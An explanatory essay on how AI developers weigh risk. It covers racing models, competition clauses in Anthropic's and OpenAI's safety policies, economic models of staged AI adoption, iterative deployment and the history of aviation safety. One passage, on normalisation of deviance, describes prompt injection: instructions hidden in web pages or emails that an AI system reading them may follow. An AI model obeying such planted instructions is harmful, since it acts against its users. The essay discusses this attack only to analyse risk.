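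When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and a larger lead lets it be more careful. If it is ahead of the second team by Δ, it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

These percentages depend on values of μ and *e* that nobody has measured for AI, so they are no use as forecasts. The model also assumes one race with one winner, whereas real developers release AI systems every few months and any of them could cause harm. Precautions do not always slow a company down, either, since customers will pay for a reliable product. But some safeguards clearly use extra resources. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

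### Competition clauses in company policies

Companies' own written rules are better evidence that racing affects AI safety. Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this commitment with promises that depend on what competitors do.

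Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. First, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Second, it will delay if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. It makes no firm promise to wait if a less careful rival is close behind. The first commitment closely resembles the public version of the racing model, where the leader's safety also depends on its lead.

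Anthropic's main reason was what it called a "collective action problem". It argued that the risk to society depends on every developer, so if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The careful companies would also lose their ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told *TIME*, as Semafor reported, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

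Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, which weakened its case for asking other companies to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need later. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, that judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was not currently possible.

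In April 2026 Anthropic added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it might pause in other circumstances too. The July version keeps that addition and the condition about a significant lead. Saying that a company may pause is weaker than promising that it will, because the company was always free to pause.

OpenAI had adopted its own competition clause in April 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk had changed, then to announce the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains the clause.

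The clause relies on marginal risk, which is the risk a product adds to what already exists. If terrorists can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, refusing the same help protects fewer people. This reasoning is reasonable for one decision, but it can go wrong when many companies apply it in turn. If five companies each raise the existing risk by a tenth, and each treats the earlier companies' products as part of the existing risk, together they raise it by 61% (1.1⁵ is about 1.61), although each measures its own increase as only 10%.

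A company that relaxes a promise has an interest in blaming its rivals, so its stated reasons do not prove its motives. Companies also sometimes take precautions despite the competitive disadvantage that the racing model describes. Within months of Anthropic's original policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, which suggests that companies sometimes copy each other's precautions as well as each other's shortcuts. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

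### The arms-race argument

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued in 2025 that talk of an AI arms race lowers safety standards. They wrote that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used the supposed race, along with speculation about existential risk, to justify looser risk thresholds than safety-critical industries would accept. They were particularly concerned about military uses, where safety standards already exist. They also objected to technologists, rather than the public, deciding how many deaths are acceptable.

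Anthropic gives the usual reply, that falling behind a less careful rival is also a risk. The racing model lends some support to both sides. In one case, five hostile teams do not know any team's capability, including their own, and each chooses a safety level of 0.4. If one team alone switches to total safety, its chance of winning falls from 20% to about 3%, while the overall chance of disaster falls only from 60% to 58%.

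But the same model shows how talk of an arms race could be self-fulfilling. If it convinces five teams that a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, when they previously thought it half as bad, the chance of disaster triples from 20% to 60%, even though their technology has not changed. The reply also depends on how close the rival is and whether it really is less careful, and a company can easily misjudge either. A company that overestimates its rival's progress or carelessness will take unnecessary risks.

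If all five teams agreed to total safety and kept to it, the risk in the race model would be zero, so both arguments support common rules. Anthropic wants third parties to decide whether each developer's safety case is adequate. OpenAI wants shared standards so that more cautious companies are not at a disadvantage. To help establish a common measure of progress, OpenAI has published how well its successive models predict text. In the race model, such openness usually increases the danger, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust an agreement needs.

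### Who chooses to build

People who consider a technology too dangerous are less likely to build it, so the developers of a risky technology may be more optimistic than other experts. Suppose ten groups could build it, and each has an independent 10% chance of badly underestimating the danger. If the groups that make this mistake go ahead and the others don't, the chance that at least one group goes ahead is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The more groups there are that could build it, the more the decision depends on the most optimistic one.

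The same thing can happen inside a company if worried employees leave. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer mention "the exodus of the most concerned" from AI developers. They also suspect that companies avoid estimating their total risk because an honest figure would scare off investors and alarm lawmakers. They wrote the essay for a series published by MIRI, and already believed that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster. Their evidence for this motive is mostly that the figures are missing, but a company might also omit them because it doesn't know how to calculate them.

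Optimism cannot fully explain why AI developers take more risk, because some of them say openly that AI could be catastrophic. Collman and colleagues recall that a key argument for founding Anthropic was that its research would help the world understand AI's risks. Someone who thinks the danger is high may still build AI if they expect others to build it anyway and trust themselves more. The field therefore attracts some people who think the technology is safe and others who think it is dangerous but less so if they are the ones building it.

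Aviation has optimists too, but they have less influence over the limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas AI companies apply their own thresholds. An aircraft manufacturer that underestimates a danger still has to convince an outside regulator that its aircraft is safe enough.

### Getting used to warning signs

Developers can also become more tolerant of risk without deciding to. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA. The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber O-rings that sealed their joints against hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to these seals, but engineers found erosion after the second flight, in 1981.

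They studied the damage, concluded that the seal had a sufficient safety margin, and kept flying. When more damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Each decision looked reasonable given the one before, and each safe return seemed to confirm it. In January 1986, after engineers had warned about launching in unusually cold weather, a joint failed and *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven crew members.

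Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers mostly followed the safety rules, while their idea of an acceptable risk gradually shifted. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to meet a schedule. *Challenger* was on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. Twenty-four flights without a disaster show only, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below about 1 in 8 per flight, so the record was much less reassuring than it must have felt.

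The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in 2025. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or email that an AI system reads, and the system may follow them. Rehberger argued that companies know about this weakness but keep giving AI systems more access and less supervision, because usually nothing bad happens.

It is harder to tell whether developers' safety policies have drifted in the same way. Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to act and replicate autonomously. In October 2024 the company decided that this level did not require stronger safeguards and made it a checkpoint for further evaluation instead. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security had to stop. Anthropic gave technical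 reasons for both changes, and those reasons may well be right.

A company learning about a new technology should change some of its early limits, because it set them when it knew very little. But NASA's engineers also had technical reasons for accepting the damaged seals. One sign of learning rather than drift is that a company tightens its limits as readily as it relaxes them. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It has weakened old thresholds and added new ones, and it says it applied the stronger safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

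## When does it make sense to run more risk early on?

Companies may have selfish reasons to take risks with a new technology, but society can still gain when they do. Early use can show whether a technology is dangerous, and that knowledge is sometimes worth the harm early use causes.

### When a trial is worth its risk

Suppose a technology would bring a benefit of 1 per period if everyone used it. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case full use also does 10 of damage per period. Releasing it to everyone has an expected value of 1 − (0.2 × 10) = −1 per period, so a regulator who had to choose between full release and a ban would ban it.

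A one-period trial on 5% of users changes the answer. The trial has an expected loss of 0.05, but if it reveals whether the technology is harmful, society can drop a harmful technology or use a harmless one for, say, ten more periods. The chance that the technology is harmless is 80%, so those ten periods have an expected value of 8, and the trial as a whole is worth 7.95.

Now suppose the harm is a single irreversible loss of 1,000, and even the small trial would trigger it. The trial is then worth about −192, because a 20% chance of losing 1,000 outweighs a gain of about 8. If the trial were only a twentieth as likely to trigger the loss, it would still be worth about −2.

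Running more risk early therefore makes sense only if the harm grows with exposure and people can undo it, or at least stop it. The trial must also have a reasonable chance of revealing the harm. If testing on 5% of users had only a 5% chance of detecting a harmful technology, a clean result would lower the chance that the technology is harmful from 20% to about 19%, and full release would still not be worth the risk.

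### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists who have modelled the release of AI disagree about whether society should hurry or wait. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) favours waiting. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might turn out to cause a disaster, and some of the sectors using it by then would be unable to switch back.

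A sector should adopt the new technology when

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *p*λη [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) − (α − δ)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the immediate gain, which is the new technology's output, α*Q*ₙ, minus the old one's, *Q*ₒ. On the right, *p* is the current probability that the new technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the loss from getting stuck, which is the old technology's lost output plus the damage δ*Q*ₙ, minus what the new technology still produces, summed over all future years. The old and new technologies grow at rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ, and society discounts the future at rate ρ.

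Adoption should be gradual because *p*, the probability that a disaster is coming, falls with every year without one. Acemoglu and Lensman start *p* at 20% and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, *p* is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should switch early, and the most dangerous ones should wait until *p* is very low. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

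If the new technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes longer, almost 60 years, although by the formula above the first sectors would switch sooner, after roughly 9 years instead of 18. Damage in this model grows with the technology's capability, so faster progress also means a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a delay of a few years loses proportionally less value.

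This result depends on damage growing with capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman held damage constant in their *Online Appendix* (2024), faster growth called for faster adoption. They think many of the feared dangers of AI do grow with capability, which is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation. The timescales are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the chance of disaster or the share of sectors that would get stuck.

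Private firms in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. AI-generated disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that a regulator could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let firms in other sectors choose when to adopt it.

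Their argument for waiting assumes that society learns about the danger just as fast when no sector uses the technology as when every sector does. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He assumes instead that harm comes to light only through real use. In his model, the chance of detecting a harmful technology equals the share of people who use it.

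This assumption reverses the advice in the opening example. A 5% trial would now be nearly useless, but a single period of full release would show whether the technology is harmful. That period would carry an expected loss of 1 and allow the same ten good periods to follow, for a total of 7. Society should therefore release the technology to everyone, watch the results, and withdraw it if it proves harmful.

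Gans's own model has two periods. Let *b* be the benefit per period, *d* the damage if the technology is harmful, and *w* the weight given to the second period. When society can reverse its decision, it should adopt fully at once if the probability of harm is below

(1 + *w*)*b* / (*d* + *wb*)

The manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoff equation gives a plus. If the benefit is 1, the damage is 10 and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first, the limit is about 17%. Without any chance to learn, it would be 10%. If society cannot reverse adoption, immediate full use makes sense only below about 5.5%. Between about 5.5% and somewhat above 10%, the best choice is to let only some people use the technology at first.

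Gans compares each case with a world in which nobody can learn anything before the second period:

| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Adopt faster | Slower if the technology looks worthwhile at first, faster if it does not |
| Without real use | No change | Slower if the technology looks worthwhile at first, otherwise no change |

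The two models therefore differ in their assumption about whether people can discover the harm without using the technology. In both models, irreversibility is a reason for caution, but only Gans's also includes a reason to hurry.

Either assumption can be right for AI, depending on the harm. A laboratory can check whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon, but it can't easily find out how a generation of students will study once they all have a chatbot. Acemoglu and Lensman give schools as an example of a place where it may be impossible to remove language models later. If so, society might discover the harm only through wide use, when it was too late to withdraw the models.

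### Limited release and a second decision

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow for something between a laboratory test and full release. A developer can release its product to a limited number of people in the first period and decide in the second whether to expand or withdraw it. The chance that a test on *n* people produces useful information is

(*n*/κ)^α

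where κ is the number of people needed to be sure of learning something, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5. A test on 100 people then has a 10% chance of being informative, and a test on 2,500 has a 50% chance.

The same formula can represent both sides of the earlier disagreement. If α is close to 0, a tiny test is almost as good as a large one, so there is little need for wide release. If α is close to 1 and κ is the whole population, the chance of learning is nearly proportional to use, as Gans assumes.

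When the risk is high enough to justify a test, the best size for the test depends on the ratio of the information's value to the expected harm of adding another user. With α at 0.5, the best size rises with the square of that ratio, until the test is large enough to guarantee an answer. Developers tend to overestimate the ratio because they bear little of the harm to outsiders and are assumed to be more optimistic than everyone else. A developer whose estimate of the ratio is twice the regulator's would test on four times as many people.

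Economists often recommend taxing a company for the harm it causes. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works when the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. An optimistic developer, however, expects to pay little and releases too much. The regulator could charge optimists more in advance, but it can't observe what developers believe, and optimists would pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

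They propose that the regulator limit the number of users in the first period and decide on wider release after seeing the results. This works even if the developer could not pay for the damage. Financial regulators already do something similar. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms try products on limited numbers of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach.

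The result is less neutral than it looks, because welfare in the model is measured by society's beliefs about the risk, and the regulator shares those beliefs. A real regulator can be too pessimistic and keep a good product from most of its users. It can also come under the influence of the companies it regulates. If the first release is irreversible, the second decision has no value, so the regulator should allow a release only if its expected benefits already exceed its expected harms.

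Developers sometimes limit a release without being told to. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model under Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues write that when they first presented their paper, people often found the idea of such voluntary limits implausible. But Anthropic set the size of that release itself, whereas in the paper's model a regulator decides, because developers will tend to choose too large a test.

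### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases successive models to the public partly to learn how they fail. The policy rests on an argument like Gans's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a 2025 interview that some long-term risks of AI are hard to imagine or model in advance, and that the only appropriate way to address them is to "ship product and learn". In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said that gradual releases also give people and institutions time to adapt, but that it might change this policy if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

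Developers need a large number of users to find some problems. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, a developer needs about 3 million conversations. A team of a hundred testers would probably never find it. Users also do things that testers don't think of. If the failure is a rude or wrong answer, the developer can correct it after release without much lasting harm.

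Critics want developers to gather more of the evidence before release. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During the pause, developers would write shared safety rules, overseen by independent experts, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This standard would put the burden of proof on developers. Gans replies that such regulation, or even the prospect of it, could delay a technology whose benefits are already better documented than its harms.

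A public launch can expose far more people to risk than a trial would. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months. If 5 million users would have revealed the same problems, the other 95 million faced the risk without adding much knowledge. OpenAI would have had commercial reasons, including competition, to release the product widely even if it had learned nothing from the release.

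Lessons from one AI system may also apply poorly to the next. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster is reassuring because it is evidence about the same technology. If developers replace a chatbot with a system that can act on its own, the chatbot's good record is weak evidence about the new system's worst failures. Iterative deployment works best when each step is small enough for old evidence to stay relevant.

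The case for learning through release is strongest for common, mild problems that developers can fix, and weakest for rare disasters. A user who obtains instructions for making a biological weapon can keep them after the developer corrects the model, and one such user may be enough to do enormous harm. OpenAI accepts part of this argument in its *Preparedness Framework*, promising to put safeguards in place before it releases models that could cause severe harm. Developers and critics still argue about how good the evidence must be before release and who should judge it.

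### Conditions for an experiment on society

Even a trial with a positive expected value can be unfair to the people in it. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience operating it to judge its risks and benefits from that experience. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Nuclear power is partly experimental, because fifty years of running reactors provide little evidence about storing waste for 10,000 years.

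Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. By the time people know what a technology does to society, it may be too entrenched to change. Wansley found a similar problem in American regulation. Van de Poel doubts that better prediction can solve the dilemma, because surprises are still likely. He proposes introducing a technology gradually, monitoring its effects and adjusting it.

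Medical researchers ask each person they experiment on for informed consent. This is hard to do for a technology that affects a whole society. The people deploying it may not be able to identify everyone at risk, and requiring unanimous consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to others. Nor can anyone fully inform people about risks that are still unknown.

Van de Poel therefore returns to the broader principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and be just. From these he derives conditions for a responsible experiment. The experiment should be the only reasonable way to gain the knowledge. The organisers should contain the risks, increase the scale deliberately, monitor the effects, and be able and willing to stop. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment. The people exposed should know about it, have some influence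 over it and be able to withdraw. Vulnerable people should get extra protection, and the organisers should reverse any harm or compensate for it.

Several of these conditions match the economists' assumptions. An experiment that nobody can stop is Gans's irreversible case, and Guerreiro and colleagues recommend increasing the scale deliberately. The models leave out the conditions on approval and withdrawal, so a release could pass every cost-benefit test while the people who bear the risk have no say in it.

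Public releases of AI meet some of the conditions better than others. Developers monitor their systems and can usually change or withdraw a model that runs on their own computers. They can't recall a model once they have published its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone may have kept a copy. People can stop using a chatbot, but they can't opt out of being targeted by fraudulent emails that criminals write with one. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, which applies van de Poel's approach to biofuels, points out that the word "experiment" suggests something people can call off. The word is therefore a poor description of an AI release that nobody can call off.

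### Why richer societies accept less risk

The amount of early risk worth taking also depends on how much people already have. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that would speed up economic growth but might cause human extinction. He measures a person's well-being at consumption *c* as

*u*(*c*) = ū + *c*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

Death counts as zero, and ū sets how good it is to be alive. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of *c* and well-being can grow without limit, but when γ is above 1, well-being can never exceed ū.

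From this Jones derives the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

*v*(*c*) = ū*c*^(γ−1) + 1/(1 − γ)

The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rises with income when γ exceeds 1. He puts it at about 6 for the United States, because Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. If γ is 2 and today's American consumption counts as 1, then ū is 7 and the formula becomes 7*c* − 1. A society half as rich would value a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and one twice as rich would value it at 13.

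Running the AI for another year is worthwhile if the extinction risk multiplied by *v*(*c*) is no greater than the growth the AI adds. If the AI adds 10% to consumption, the poorer society should accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, today's United States about 1.7%, and the richer society about 0.8%. Richer societies should accept less risk because extra consumption means less to people who already have a lot, and they have more to lose by dying.

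Tolerance for risk should therefore fall as a society gets richer, even if its technology doesn't mature. If Jones is right, a rich country today has reason to be stricter with AI than it was with older industries in their early years, when it was poorer.

In his simplest model, Jones assumes the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% extinction risk in each year of use. With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start using the AI at either value of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

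He also considers cut-off risks, the largest one-off chance of extinction worth accepting for permanently better prospects. The cut-offs below come from his formula, assuming that growth would otherwise be 2% a year and that society discounts the future at 2% a year. Half of that discount rate reflects each person's 1% yearly chance of dying.

| γ | Growth rises to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite | Growth rises to 10% and death rates halve |
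|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | Any risk short of certainty | 59% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a modest risk, because wealth can raise well-being only up to a limit. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because the gain and the possible loss are then both years of life.

The cut-offs are high partly because the assumed benefits are very large. If AI raised growth only from 2% to 3%, the cut-off for γ = 2 would be 1.5% instead of 4.9%. Giving future generations more weight also lowers this cut-off, from 4.9% to 3.5% with a discount rate of 1%.

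A single cut-off also hides disagreement about how much risk to accept. Jones notes that poor people would be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for higher living standards. But an extinction risk falls on everyone, so whoever releases the technology chooses the level of risk for both groups.

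## How did aviation come to accept so little risk?

Early flying was far more dangerous than airline travel is now, but most of the danger fell on people who had chosen it. Some of the best early figures come from the US airmail service, which began in 1918 and used the Post Office's own pilots until 1927.

USPS's *Sky high* gives one airmail pilot death for every 97,493 miles flown in 1919, or roughly one per 1,000 hours in the air at about 100 miles an hour. Smithsonian magazine's *Delivering the Mail Was Once One of the Riskiest Jobs in America* counts 32 deaths among about 230 pilots, or about one in seven. Most of the first aircraft were war surplus, and Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that they had no radios, navigation aids or instruments. Hundreds of people still applied for the job, and a museum curator told Smithsonian magazine that the pilots "all understood the bargain they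 had made".

But the pilots did not accept every risk. Otto Praeger, the official in charge, insisted on a fixed schedule even in fog. In July 1919, after two weeks with 15 crashes and two deaths, one pilot refused to take off, and the others on the eastern seaboard joined him. According to HistoryNet, the strike lasted less than a week, and officials in Washington lost the power to decide when it was safe to fly.

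Pilots kept dying after the strike. Of the first 40 pilots, three died in 1919 and nine in 1920, when the service extended its route across the continent. The government then lit the route with beacons, and the Post Office bought better instruments and more reliable engines. According to USPS, the rate several years later was one pilot death per 1.3 million miles, about a thirteenth of the 1919 rate.

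### Licences, treaties and investigations

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the US Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, write traffic rules and investigate accidents. Much of the industry had asked for federal regulation because it expected the public to avoid an unregulated business. Airlines still depended on mail contracts, and according to Smithsonian magazine, they could not cover their costs from passengers until the mid-1930s.

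The department was now investigating accidents that its own mistakes might have caused. In 1935 an airliner crash in Missouri killed US Senator Bronson Cutting. The department's investigators mainly blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department's navigation aids. In 1938 Congress created a separate Air Safety Board, but it lasted only two years. The United States did not get a lasting replacement until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened in 1967. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1975.

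Fifty-two countries signed the Chicago Convention in December 1944. They agreed to recognise each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licences if these met minimum standards set by a new body, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The convention also requires a country to hold an inquiry when a foreign aircraft has a serious accident there, and allows the aircraft's home country to send observers.

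Under ICAO's investigation rules, first adopted in 1951, the sole purpose of an inquiry is now to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, people suing for damages cannot use the NTSB's accident report as evidence. A mechanic who forgot a bolt therefore has less reason to hide the mistake from investigators. Courts can still assign blame, but only in separate proceedings.

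### How the industry prevents repeat accidents

A manufacturer needs the regulator's approval for an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in that aircraft. If a problem appears later, the FAA can ground a whole fleet or issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires owners to inspect or repair their aircraft.

These powers work only if the regulator uses them. In 1972 a cargo door blew open on a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. Instead of ordering changes, the FAA let the manufacturer recommend them to airlines. Two years later a cargo door failed in the same way on a DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died. The FAA made thorough changes to the door compulsory only after that crash.

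Another accident in 1974 showed the value of sharing reports of near misses. A TWA crew approaching Washington misread an ambiguous procedure, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

In 1976 the FAA set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

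Pilots can't report a problem they haven't noticed, so airlines also study data from routine flights. If many crews approach one airport too fast, the airline can change its training or ask for a different approach before anyone crashes. British airlines pioneered this in the 1960s. ICAO has required it for operators of large airliners since 2005, while American airlines do it voluntarily.

| Year | Accident | Deaths | Change that followed |
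|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | Wooden wing fails on a TWA Fokker, Kansas | 8 | Government grounds the type; airlines move to metal aircraft |
| 1935 | TWA airliner crashes, Missouri | 5 | Separate investigating board (1938) |
| 1956 | Two airliners collide over the Grand Canyon | 128 | Law creating the FAA (1958) |
| 1974 | DC-10 loses its cargo door near Paris | 346 | Compulsory changes to the door |
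| 1974 | TWA airliner hits a mountain, Virginia | 92 | Alarms that warn of approaching ground; confidential reporting (1976) |
| 1977 | Two Boeing 747s collide on a runway, Tenerife | 583 | Standard radio phrases; training for junior crew to challenge captains |
| 1986 | Airliner and light aircraft collide over Cerritos, California | 82 | Compulsory collision-avoidance equipment |

An accident did not necessarily cause the change that followed it. Engineers had been working on collision avoidance since the 1950s, for example, and the Cerritos crash mainly gave Congress a reason to require equipment that was nearly ready.

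### The fall in the death rate

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated the chance that a passenger who boards a commercial flight anywhere in the world will die on it. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives their results:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
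| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

At the first rate, someone who took one flight a day would fly for an average of about 960 years before dying in a crash, compared with about 37,500 years at the last rate. The figures include deliberate attacks but exclude deaths from Covid-19 caught on aircraft, which the study estimated separately at about 4,760 worldwide from March 2020 to the end of 2022.

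More recent data use a different measure, fatal accidents per flight. Airways reports industry figures of one per 5.6 million flights in 2021–25, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–16. Figures for single years are much less reliable. Deaths rose from 244 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, according to New Mobility News' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), but 241 of those killed in 2025 were aboard one Air India flight.

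### Did tolerance fall or ability rise?

Airlines may have become safer because people stopped putting up with crashes, or because engineers and crews learned how to prevent them.

Some of the improvement clearly came from new technology. A regulator in 1950 could not have required a ground-proximity alarm, because nobody had invented one. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that aircraft whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits have 91% fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight than the previous generation. Airbus sells such aircraft, and newer aircraft may also have better-trained crews, so the computers may not explain the whole difference. But the comparison covers more than 293 million flights.

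The Concorde regulators also derived the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours from the accident rate that airlines had already achieved.

Regulators have relaxed some rules as equipment improved. From 1953, American airliners with two engines generally had to stay within an hour of an airport, in case one engine failed. In 1985 the FAA began allowing up to two hours for aircraft whose engines had proved reliable in service. Airlines used some of the gain in reliability to make ocean crossings cheaper.

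The FAA's use of its powers is better evidence of falling tolerance for risk. After a DC-10's door failed in 1972 without killing anyone, the FAA accepted voluntary repairs. When batteries overheated on two Boeing 787s in January 2013, again without deaths, it grounded every 787 in the United States. The FAA already had the power to ground aircraft in 1972, so new technology cannot explain the difference.

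Aviation probably came to accept less risk partly because more of the people flying were passengers. Airmail pilots could judge the weather and, after the strike, refuse to fly, but passengers can do neither. People tolerate less risk when they can't control it, and an airline that frightens passengers loses their business, so this lower tolerance would have mattered more as airlines came to depend on passengers.

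Total deaths fell too. Cirium, an aviation data company, puts passenger deaths at about 1,000 a year before 2000, 304 a year in the 2010s, and about 137 a year in the five years to 2024. If the public had only wanted deaths to stay constant as traffic grew, airlines could have stopped improving safety while the risk per flight was still much higher.

Safety also varies greatly between countries with access to much the same technology. Barnett and Reig Torra put the risk per boarding in 2018–22 at about 1 in 80 million in the two safest groups of countries, and about 36 times as high in the rest. Access to safe aircraft is evidently not enough to close this gap, which could reflect a shortage of money and skilled inspectors as much as a greater tolerance of risk.

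The public's falling tolerance for accidents and the industry's growing ability to prevent them probably reinforced each other. Once equipment could prevent most mid-air collisions, another collision would look like negligence instead of bad luck, and legislators would find it easier to make airlines pay for the equipment.

### Downer's argument about experience

Aviation's record is puzzling because no feasible amount of testing can show that a new system will fail less than once in a billion hours. Downer (2024) argues in *Rational Accidents* that analysis cannot show this either, and that the industry instead relies on long experience with designs that change slowly.

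The official method combines tests with calculation. If either of two parts can do a job, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million, provided the failures are independent, which they often aren't. If just 1% of one part's failures also disable the other, the chance of losing both is about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), Downer gives the example that birds fly in flocks, so a bird strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely.

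Tests have to resemble real conditions in every way that matters, but engineers can't be sure they know all of those ways. To see whether an engine can survive a bird strike, they fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but they still disagree about the right species, number and speed. A small mistake in these choices matters a great deal to a claim that the engine will fail no more than once in a billion hours, though it would hardly matter if one failure in 1,000 hours were acceptable.

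Yet airliners have generally been about as reliable as the calculations predicted. Downer argues that this is because new airliners differ little from earlier ones. Regulators know how often earlier models failed, check that the changes are small, and expect a similar record. Manufacturers also learn from failures that their tests missed. After two De Havilland Comets broke up in the early 1950s, investigators found that stress had concentrated at the corners of their rectangular windows, so later airliners had rounded windows. Such a specific lesson is useful only for aircraft with similar bodies.

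Manufacturers have given up a lot to keep designs stable. Computerised flight controls and new composite materials were expected to make aircraft lighter and cut fuel bills, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades.

Downer uses Concorde to show what happens when an airliner departs from the usual design. Concorde made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, while Boeing's 737 made about 232 million flights over the same period. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is weak evidence for this, because it is compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from about 1 in 9,000 flights to 1 in 2 million. The day before the crash, the same method would have given Concorde a perfect record. The example does show that 50,000 flights are too few to estimate an airliner's crash rate with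 much precision.

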